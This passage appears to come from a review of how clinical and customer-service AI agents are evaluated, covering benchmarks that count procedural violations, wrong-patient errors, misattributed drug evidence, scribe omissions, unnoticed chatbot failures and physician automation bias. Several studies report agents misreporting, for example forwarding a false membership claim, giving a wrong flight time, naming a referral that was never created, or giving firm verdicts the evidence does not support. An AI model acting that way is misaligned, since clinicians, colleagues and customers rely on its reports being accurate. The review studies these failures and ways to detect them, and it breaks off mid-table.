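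*PhysicianBench* reports a related failure in which an agent wrote a care plan that named an urgent cardiology referral but never created the referral in the record. A colleague reading the plan could reasonably think the referral was under way, but the cardiology department would have received nothing. A test environment can expose this failure only if it saves what the agent writes. The MedAgentBench server does not, so Ghafouri treats the orders there as proposals rather than completed actions.

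### Correct results with broken procedures

Checking the final state would not have exposed the failures studied by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*. They examined runs that had passed on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents. A passing run kept its credit only if it also met six requirements. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it said it had done, report data accurately, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions. In symbols,

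U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆,

where U is 1 if the run passed the benchmark and each I is 1 if the agent met that requirement. A single violation makes U′ zero.

| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

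Between 27% and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Excluding the corrupt successes also changed the models' ranking. Mistral-Large-3 passed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking but fewer without a violation. A company choosing between them by benchmark score alone would have picked the one that broke the rules more often.

In one of GPT-5's passing runs, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary that described the customer as a Gold member. The benchmark awarded full marks because the agent had looked up the account and not changed the database. The colleague had only the summary and might well have granted compensation that the customer was not entitled to. In another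 run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the correct flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

GPT-5 also judged the violations, using the company policy, the task's reference answer and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that it flagged as corrupt and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. These figures are compatible with the poor performance of Advani's judges, because Cao and colleagues asked narrower questions and checked only whether the flags were correct. They did not check the other runs for violations, so the number of corrupt successes that the judge missed is unknown. Some of the runs that GPT-5 graded were also its own.

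The violations also vary greatly in seriousness. An unanswered question and an unauthorized charge both disqualify a run, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weighting violations by risk would be an improvement. Some violations, such as the wrong departure time, did not help the agent reach the result. The 78% figure is best read as the share of Mistral-Large-3's airline successes with at least one violation, not the share that endangered a customer.

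*MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks with formally validated checks of each trajectory, and none followed the procedures with very high reliability. This suggests that such lapses are not an artifact of using an LLM as the judge.

### Unsound investigations of patient records

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in medicine in *CliniCARE-Bench*. The team, led by the data company Scale AI, built 25 scenarios with clinicians and applied each to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, making 750 cases. The agent acts as an auditor investigating a question about past care. In one scenario, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the right baseline for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and then check for a rise of at least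 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times that baseline.

The agent can answer yes or no, or report that data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous. Clinicians also listed required steps and prohibited shortcuts for each scenario. For example, an agent must not treat the time of an order as the time of the procedure, or infer a diagnosis from a billing code alone. An LLM judge checks the agent's report and logged tool calls against these rules. It accepts the agent's statements about its method only if the log supports them.

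The 16 systems gave the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped counting correct verdicts that involved a shortcut the clinicians had prohibited, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%, which means that about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell the least, with about one in sixteen of its correct verdicts involving one.

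All 16 systems also gave firm answers that the evidence did not support. When the correct response was to withhold judgment, they answered yes or no in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. They made the opposite mistake, withholding judgment when the record settled the question, in only 7.3% to 16.5%.

A shorter article by Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), with the same main title, explains for lay readers the case of a patient with cirrhosis who was admitted with confusion caused by liver failure. The question was whether the record established what triggered the confusion. The patient had stopped taking the drug that clears the relevant toxins, which is a plausible trigger. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, which can harbor a dangerous infection, and nobody had sampled it. The correct verdict was therefore that data were missing.

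Thirteen systems answered yes or no anyway. Seven of them stated that the infection had been ruled out, relying on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray instead of the missing test. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the test was missing but still answered no. A clinician who read only the yes-or-no answer would not have learned that the test was missing, but could have found out by searching the record for a fluid result.

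The three systems that gave the correct verdict documented none of the required steps, but their answers still pass the stricter count because they took no prohibited shortcut. The figure of one in five therefore leaves out correct verdicts from agents that skipped required work without taking a prohibited shortcut. An agent that skipped a laboratory lookup could pass in the same way, unless the clinicians had listed that omission as a prohibited shortcut.

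The reference verdicts have limits too. Three AI models produced them from the full scenario specifications, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 75 and agreed with 64 of the 70 that had a majority verdict. They worked from the models' reports rather than the records, so they could have missed evidence that all three models overlooked. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models, and it was also the main judge and one of the systems under test. A panel of five judges gave similar overall scores for procedure but disagreed on 16% of the individual criteria. The results are good evidence that corrupt verdicts occur, but not that small differences between systems are real.

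### Whether a right result by a wrong route is harmless

A patient with a magnesium level of 1.4 gets the same 2 grams of magnesium whether or not the agent checked the level. Skipping the lookup does no harm in this case, but that does not mean hospitals should judge agents by results alone.

If the next patient has a magnesium level of 1.9 and needs no magnesium, an agent that skips the lookup again will order the drug anyway. Its order for the earlier patient was correct only because that patient's level happened to be low, which the agent never checked, so the result is poor evidence that it will order correctly for other patients.

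Result-based testing can catch a shortcut without anyone inspecting the agent's procedure, if the test includes enough patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the one with a level of 1.9. The 15 medication tasks that Ghafouri added to MedAgentBench all concern patients whose records show a need for replacement. On these tasks, an agent that always ordered the drug would never be wrong about whether to order it, although it could still get the dose wrong.

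Choosing patients at random does not reliably solve this, because a small test can miss a rare error. If the shortcut produces a wrong order for 2% of patients, the unsafe agent has about a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) of a perfect score on a test with 15 random patients. Inspecting the procedure is most valuable when a shortcut usually works, as it does here. The missing laboratory request is evident from the tool calls in the first run.

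Procedures also protect people who never see how the agent reached its result. The colleague who received the false Gold membership had no reason to look it up again, because the agent had just done so. A physician may likewise rely on a report that the agent checked the magnesium level when deciding the next dose.

Some departures from procedure deserve less concern. An agent that reads the potassium result before the magnesium result, when the instructions list magnesium first, has probably changed nothing that matters. Evaluators can distinguish harmless departures from serious ones by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If the magnesium level in a test record rises from 1.4 to 1.9 and the agent still orders 2 grams, the order did not depend on the level. *PatientFlowSynth* uses a similar design for chart searches, keeping the question and decision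 rule the same across four versions of the evidence.

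## Wrong patients, wrong sources and missing facts

An agent can carry out every step of the magnesium run in the right order but read the level of the patient in the next bed. The value is real, and the dose follows correctly from it. This is misbinding, which means attaching correct information to the wrong patient or subject. An agent can also leave out a fact that would change the decision, such as an allergy, even when everything it writes is true. Both errors are hard to see because each visible part of the text is plausible.

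### Records that belong to someone else

Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, tested whether agents notice when a record belongs to another patient. They built a record environment from MIMIC-IV emergency department data and told each agent to copy diagnosis codes from visit headers into the patient's record. The agent had one tool to extract a code and another to store it, and could write "UNKNOWN" if it was uncertain. Each batch contained ten records from one patient. One batch had no alterations. In each of the other three, the researchers altered a single visit by replacing its header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the age.

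Six models made 1.2 million tool calls. GPT-4.1 wrote "UNKNOWN" in 17.4% of runs with a swapped header, but never when only a digit or the age had changed. GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of the swapped headers and less than 1% of the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat identified no mismatches, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. The other models rarely abstained.

A grader that compared each stored code with the code in the header would have passed these runs, because the agents copied the codes accurately. Only an observer who also compared the header with the rest of the patient's record could have found the error.

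It is unclear whether the agents were asked to check that the patient identities matched. Klang and colleagues describe an instruction to copy codes and an option to abstain, but their summary of the design mentions no instruction to compare identities. Any hospital would consider a code in the wrong patient's record a failure, whatever the agent's instructions were. But the phrase "don't care" in the paper's title overstates the results, which show what these models did when apparently nobody mentioned identity.

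Such an instruction would itself affect the outcome, which is a good reason to leave it out. For the same reason, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which gives imaging agents false findings, never asks them whether they noticed a conflict. But a hospital could easily tell its agent to compare the name and number first, and the experiment does not show how much that would help. Calculating a Δ from the 17.4% would also require the rate of "UNKNOWN" answers on the clean batch.

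All of these models are now old. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer agents in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on synthetic radiology records. The study's software checked patient consistency in every run, so the results cannot show whether the agents would have noticed a wrong patient without help. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, found that even the strongest agents presented what a tool returned without checking it against the patient's request, so patients could receive wrong information, such as the wrong specialty or arrival time. This suggests that newer agents still accept tool output unchecked, but neither study repeats Klang's test.

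A short program can compare identities without a language model. Ghafouri's rule-based checker does so, and the wrong-patient faults in that study, half of which leave the final answer unchanged, follow the requirement to use at least two patient identifiers. Suppose an agent working on a task for patient g takes data from a source s and writes them into a record r. The check could be

pass = [number(g) = number(s) = number(r)] ∧ [birth date(s) = birth date(r)].

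A swapped header fails both parts of the check, and a changed digit fails the first part. A shifted age fails the second part if the header gives a birth date, or an age that the program can compare with a birth date. The program finds a single wrong digit as easily as a completely different header.

Developers can also restrict which charts an agent's tools can open. Chatrath and colleagues report that the tools in CliniCARE-Bench open a single patient's chart, which makes it harder for an agent to use another patient's laboratory result by accident.

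Neither measure helps if the identifiers were wrong before the agent started. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's label on a blood tube, the result goes into the wrong chart with a matching number. If a clinician opens the wrong chart and then gives the agent its task, g, s and r all agree, but the agent treats the wrong patient. A scanned letter or dictated note may have no number to compare.

### Real evidence about the wrong drug

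Agents often answer questions about a drug by searching a collection of documents and writing from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes a failure in which the answer presents clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the reader and does not imply intent.

Suppose a clinician asks how well drug X works, and the search returns a trial in which 40% of patients responded to drug Y. The agent writes that 40% of patients responded to X and cites the trial. A citation check confirms that the trial exists, a hallucination check finds the 40% in a retrieved document, and a faithfulness check finds nothing in the answer that came from outside the sources. The usual checks pass the answer because they don't require the drug in the claim to match the drug in the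 trial.

Some automated checks score entailment, which is whether one text follows from another. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, found that these scores could not reliably detect unsupported claims, because a source may neither support nor contradict a claim. For example, a trial of drug Y does not contradict a claim about drug X, but it does not support the claim either.

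Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models with a factorial benchmark, which combines several conditions in different ways to separate their effects. Under the most adverse conditions, the models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases. Fine-tuning on medical or biomedical text did not prevent it, as models trained this way had error rates of up to 86.7%.

Those are worst-case rates. In a retrieval system already in use, the team found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs, and in 13.6% of the pairs with recently approved drugs. This may be because less has been published about new drugs, so the search returns more about older, related ones.

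In another test, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Misattribution disappeared, and all the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the model made up its evidence. A hospital that filtered out documents about related drugs might therefore still get wrong answers, but existing checks would have a better chance of catching them.

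*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* reviewed 29 letters written by ChatGPT-5. One letter, for the phosphate binder Velphoro, cited the INNO2VATE trial. The trial is real, but it tested vadadustat, a treatment for anemia. An insurer who checked only that the trial existed would have missed the error. This was the only clearly unrelated trial cited in the 29 letters, so the error does occur in ordinary use, but the study is weak evidence of how often.

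An agent can also attribute a fact to the wrong examination. In one task in the radiology study, GLM-5.3 had to record whether anyone had communicated the findings of a CT scan that showed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Nobody had, but according to the report on the previous day's chest X-ray, someone had passed on the X-ray finding, fluid around the lung, by telephone. The agent correctly recorded the embolism as not communicated, then added the fluid to the same CT overview as "communicated in person". A colleague could have concluded that the treating team already knew about the scan. A deterministic rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination.

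That rule is the counterpart of the patient check. Each document carries a code for its subject, and the program rejects a citation if the code doesn't match the subject of the claim. This works well when a document has one subject, but a trial that compares X with Y carries both codes, so the program would accept the citation whichever drug the agent credited.

Matching the text itself does not solve this. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used pattern matching to extract doses from US drug labels. The remaining errors were in meaning, such as an adult dose recorded as pediatric or a maintenance dose recorded as a maximum. A language model was therefore asked four separate questions about every candidate dose, the first being whether the text gave a dose of that drug at all.

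Caruzzo and colleagues tested a method for checking whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Against human labels, it had 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall. If those figures held in the deployed system, about 78 of every 1,000 answers would cite inapplicable evidence, and the check would catch 77 of them and raise two or three false alarms. They say no existing framework includes such a check, though *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes a related method that compares entities with retrieved evidence.

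A document about the right subject can also be wrong. Eminovic and colleagues put a plausible misleading statement into one outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. With only the standard system checks in place, agents made a high-severity error in 14.9% of clean runs and 25.0% of runs with a misleading statement. Adding eleven deterministic rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited source existed and was current, lowered the overall rate from 19.4% to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding an LLM checker that saw every document available to the agent lowered it further to 13.2%, but about two thirds of the actions blocked in that set-up were harmless.

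The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, about equally often whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the high-severity false statements they wrote in those runs cited it. Eminovic and colleagues tried a more powerful checker with two agents and found no further reduction in errors, though the result is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Correcting these errors may require a second source that contradicts the misleading document, or a person who already knows the relevant facts, such as which side the lung collapsed on.

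### Facts that are not there

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that retrieval systems can mislead patients even when the content is literally accurate and comes from source documents. A system can do this by leaving out facts, for example, and an omission is harder to check for than a false statement.

To check whether a clinical note is faithful to a consultation, a judge can take each statement in the note and look for support in the transcript. To check whether the note is complete, it first has to work out which facts belong there. If N is the note, T is the transcript and F(T) is the set of facts from T that the note should contain, the two tests are:

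- Faithful: every statement in N has support in T.
- Complete: every fact in F(T) appears in N.

The judge has N in front of it, but usually nobody has given it F(T).

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for notes like those written by ambient scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They could not use clinicians' reference notes as an answer key because all 98 they audited differed materially from the consultation transcripts. Instead, they extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes, and made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202.

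The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed copy below the clean one, with ties counted as half. For a judge that answers only yes or no, this equals ½ + Δ/2, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a Δ of zero. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The judges had the full transcript, so they had the information needed to detect the omissions they missed.

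In practice there is no clean copy of the note to compare with. When the yes-or-no judges saw one note at a time and were told to check completeness, they flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. Different wording, more votes per note and automated prompt optimization changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did little to help them tell notes with omissions from clean ones.

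These judges all used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off, to match the cost limits of routine use. When Fox and colleagues ran two of the designs on a Gemini-family model, which cannot run without reasoning, the gap between detecting added and missing content remained. But one of those judges flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of clean ones, so the severity of the weakness varies by model. Fox works at Composo, and the team also tested the judge from its own production evaluation, which scored 0.518 on omissions.

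Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts established in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. This let it check for specific facts instead of searching for anything that might be missing. A pipeline built this way flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean ones. A single prompt that asked for the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

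That is a real improvement, but detection is still far from reliable. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the single prompt would catch about 55 of them, miss 95 and raise about 53 false alarms. Fox and colleagues also found that the thresholds from their benchmark did not transfer to notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them.

Both methods miss an omission when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section while the clinician's impression still refers to it. The judge then counts the fact as present, even though the record of the examination is incomplete. In the clean notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

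A program can check deterministically for omissions only if the list of facts to check already exists in structured form. For an agent in an EHR, the program could check that the draft includes each of the patient's recorded allergies, current drugs and abnormal results. It could also compare what the agent retrieved with what it wrote. *PhysicianBench* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved a diagnosis code for a patient with adrenal insufficiency but left it out of its output, then confused the primary and secondary forms of the disease. Comparing the retrieved codes with those in the output would have flagged the omission.

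Such a program can't find a fact that the patient mentioned but nobody entered in the record. It also can't judge relevance, so an agent could pass its check by copying every entry into the note, which would bury the important ones.

### Scribe errors in the record

In *One note in three*, the same team studied the errors that commercial scribes make (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They ran 142 consultations through three products and collected 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings from UK primary care with actors as patients, 45 US encounters and 40 scenarios that the team wrote.

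Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven of them for a particular kind of error, and proposed 13,678 candidates. The 5,898 that it rated important enough went to two models from different companies, which had instructions to refute each one if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which reduce to roughly 265 distinct errors once repeats are grouped. At least one finding remained in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The largest clusters were:

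| Error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or drugs missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | Patient answers the allergy question, but the note gives no allergy status |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | Name is inaudible, and the note uses the brand name of a chemotherapy drug |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | Clinician suspects gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice |
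| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific date |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | Note of a telephone call reports examination findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | ECG still to be arranged appears as performed that day |

The products had no patient record to draw on, which probably inflated the number of invented names and dates. Without those two types of error, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. A scribe connected to an EHR would usually have the patient's name, but the census does not show how such a scribe would handle a conflict between the conversation and the record.

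The standard of review matters even more. When the team replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one on a sample of the notes, using the same model and evidence, the share of candidates that passed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The "one note in three" figure therefore comes from one published procedure and should not be compared with a vendor's figure obtained by another.

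Two clinicians reviewed separate samples. One upheld 20 of 21 findings and the other upheld all 12. They also judged all 13 of the candidates mixed into these samples that the strict standard had rejected to be real errors. Either the standard discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error, and we cannot tell which from these samples.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. Different standards could explain the gap. But the census used language models to search for errors, and the companion study suggests that they are worst at finding omissions, so the census may have missed many.

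Unlike agents, these three scribes did not search records or place orders. They only turned conversations into text, but their notes go into the record that agents read. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. An agent that later read the chart could leave aspirin out of the orders for a suspected heart attack. Its full trajectory would look correct because it acted on the right patient and relied on what the EHR returned. To find the error, someone would have to listen to the recording or ask the patient.

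An agent that talks to patients could ask them for missing facts. In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at the health company Verily that compares what patients tell a coaching agent with their FHIR record. It flags conflicts, such as when a patient has stopped taking a drug that the record still lists as active. The comparison step found 84.4% of planted discrepancies when tested in isolation. Performance fell by 13.6% when it used facts that another language-model step had extracted from the conversation. Pugh and colleagues traced the loss to clinical details that the extraction step had left out.

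## Errors that users and clinicians do not notice

Checking the record would not have exposed the invented aspirin allergy, but the clinician who heard the consultation could have deleted it from the draft. Hospitals rely on people to make such corrections, and clinicians still review most of what agents produce. Studies of chatbot users and physicians show how often that reliance is justified.

### Failures without a complaint

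The largest count comes from general chatbot use. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analyzed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled each conversation. A failure was visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request, and invisible if the user gave no sign of it. A mixed case contained both kinds.

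| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

A company that relied on complaints or corrections to find failures would have missed 79% of the 62,557 failed conversations. A hospital dashboard that counts complaints has the same weakness.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures into eight patterns they call archetypes. The most common is the walkaway, in which the user stops writing without getting what they needed. In a silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. A parent might ask whether a child can take ibuprofen with a particular antibiotic and get a competent guide to ibuprofen doses. In a confidence trap, the chatbot states something false with certainty, often with real-sounding sources,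 and the user accepts it. Each of these three patterns was more common than visible failure.

The rarer patterns mostly appear only in longer conversations. The chatbot drifts from the original goal, contradicts itself without saying so, repeats the same answer despite corrections, or fixes only part of a mistake. The eighth archetype covers failures that fit none of the others, and only ten conversations fell into it.

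Software development had the strongest association with visible failure. Potts and Sudhof point out that its users are often experts who can verify the results. The simulated phone customers who could test their own connection had a similar advantage.

The chatbots in WildChat ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The original answers failed in 41.7% of these exchanges, compared with under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the same three archetypes dominated. Sonnet's answers no longer drifted off topic, and the share with unstated assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. But the share that gave users more than they asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

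### What the 79% measures

A user who gives no sign of a failure may still have noticed it. If a user spots a wrong answer, closes the window and looks the matter up elsewhere, the failure counts as invisible, just as it does when a user believes the answer. The instructions to the annotating model group these cases together by defining an invisible failure as one the user "did not catch" or did not react to, although a transcript can show only the reaction.

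Also, 63% of the conversations ended after the chatbot's first answer, so they contain no user reply that could have included a complaint. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible falls to 50%. The test with newer models used only single exchanges, and no user saw the new answers. It is good evidence that failures became rarer, but its design made it almost certain that most of them would count as invisible.

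The labels are less certain than the large sample suggests. Three language models first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. The final annotator then read a short report of those tags instead of the conversation. To test the method, Potts and Sudhof compared the labels of two models on 10,000 conversations, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

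where p₀ is how often the two annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.84 when both models read the tag reports, but 0.62 when they read the conversations themselves. For the walkaway, the most common archetype, the models reading conversations agreed only 49% of the time. Two annotators who share a summary will tend to agree even where the summary is wrong, so the higher figure says little about accuracy.

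Potts and Sudhof argue that their annotators could find failures reliably because they were much more capable than the chatbots in WildChat. That argument doesn't apply to the newer answers, some of which Opus 4.6 both wrote and graded, so the newer models' true failure rate may be higher than 10%.

The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and cover topics from fiction to computer code. The users were not clinicians at work and the chatbot could not place orders, so the 79% cannot be used to estimate how many errors a physician would miss. It does show that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works.

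### Skilled users see more failures

In a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, the same researchers (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined whether skill with AI helps. They sampled 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and based their main analysis on the 20,969 that remained after they removed a viral recipe for image prompts and what seems to have been an automated chat in a gaming group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency from behavior such as refining a request or questioning an answer.

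| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Fluent users had more failures mainly because they attempted harder tasks. Their conversations were also longer, which gave the chatbot more chances to go wrong, and the annotator could see from each correction they made that something had failed. In a statistical model that accounted for length, complexity and subject, greater fluency was associated with more success.

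The least and most fluent users differ less in invisible failures than the percentages suggest, because the two groups had very different total numbers of failures. About 21% of the least fluent users' conversations contained only invisible failures, compared with 14% for the most fluent. Fluent users exposed many failures by pushing back, but they also had many mixed cases, in which they caught one problem and let another pass. Including these, about 21% of the least fluent users' conversations and about 26% of the most fluent users' contained a problem that the user never flagged.

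Part of the result is also true by definition, because the annotator rated users as fluent if they questioned and corrected the chatbot, and labeled failures as visible if the user questioned or corrected it. A fairer test would measure users' fluency before the conversation.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Fluency in these studies means skill with AI rather than knowledge of the subject. Physicians know the subject but are still prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias can lead a physician to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

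A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the first form between June and August 2025. The 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each was in.

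Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group with flawed advice lost an average of about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

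However, the comparison group received correct advice, so some of that loss may come from physicians missing out on help rather than being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study that gives better evidence of harm because it included a baseline. In that simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

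*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a better way to isolate the influence of bad advice. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions only in a randomly selected subset. Overall, the assistant helped, as physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without.

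When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The advice could have caused only the 17-point difference, which might be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). One of the three researchers works for the assistant's manufacturer, and the cases were deliberately difficult.

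The 38.8% matters for human review regardless of the size of the gap, because some wrong suggestions are mistakes a competent physician would also make with the same information. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to catch it.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of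 specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Such deference may depend little on whether the advice comes from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarized in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label. A senior physician who signs off a trainee's plan has the same weakness, but an agent can produce far more plans for approval than a trainee can.

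One recent trial reduced automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal. Each rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

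The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light also depends on the three models detecting the error. If none of them detects a missing allergy, the physician gets a green light and may then check less carefully than with no light.

### Approving an action and reviewing its evidence

The physicians in these trials had the full case, but a clinician who approves an agent's order may have only the agent's summary. If that summary misreports the magnesium level, the clinician can confirm only that the dose fits the reported level.

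Two things must go right for the review to work. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for teaching trainee doctors to use AI scribes, says that the reviewer must be competent at reviewing and that the review must actually happen. In symbols, the share of errors caught is

c = r × d,

where r is the share of faulty orders for which the clinician opens the evidence, and d is the share of errors that the clinician recognizes after doing so. If a clinician opens the record for 30% of orders and would recognize 80% of errors there, c is 24%. A hospital's log may show that the clinician approved every order, but 100% approval is compatible with any value of r. The framework's criticism is that published studies of AI scribes measure neither condition. They mostly report time saved and the burden on staff. Fan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in research on medical agents, where clinician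 oversight receives less consistent assessment than accuracy.

Requiring clinicians to look at evidence raises r, but d depends on what they see. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with CORA, an agent that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites passages for its answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

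Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The effect of the citations depended on whether the physicians believed them:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
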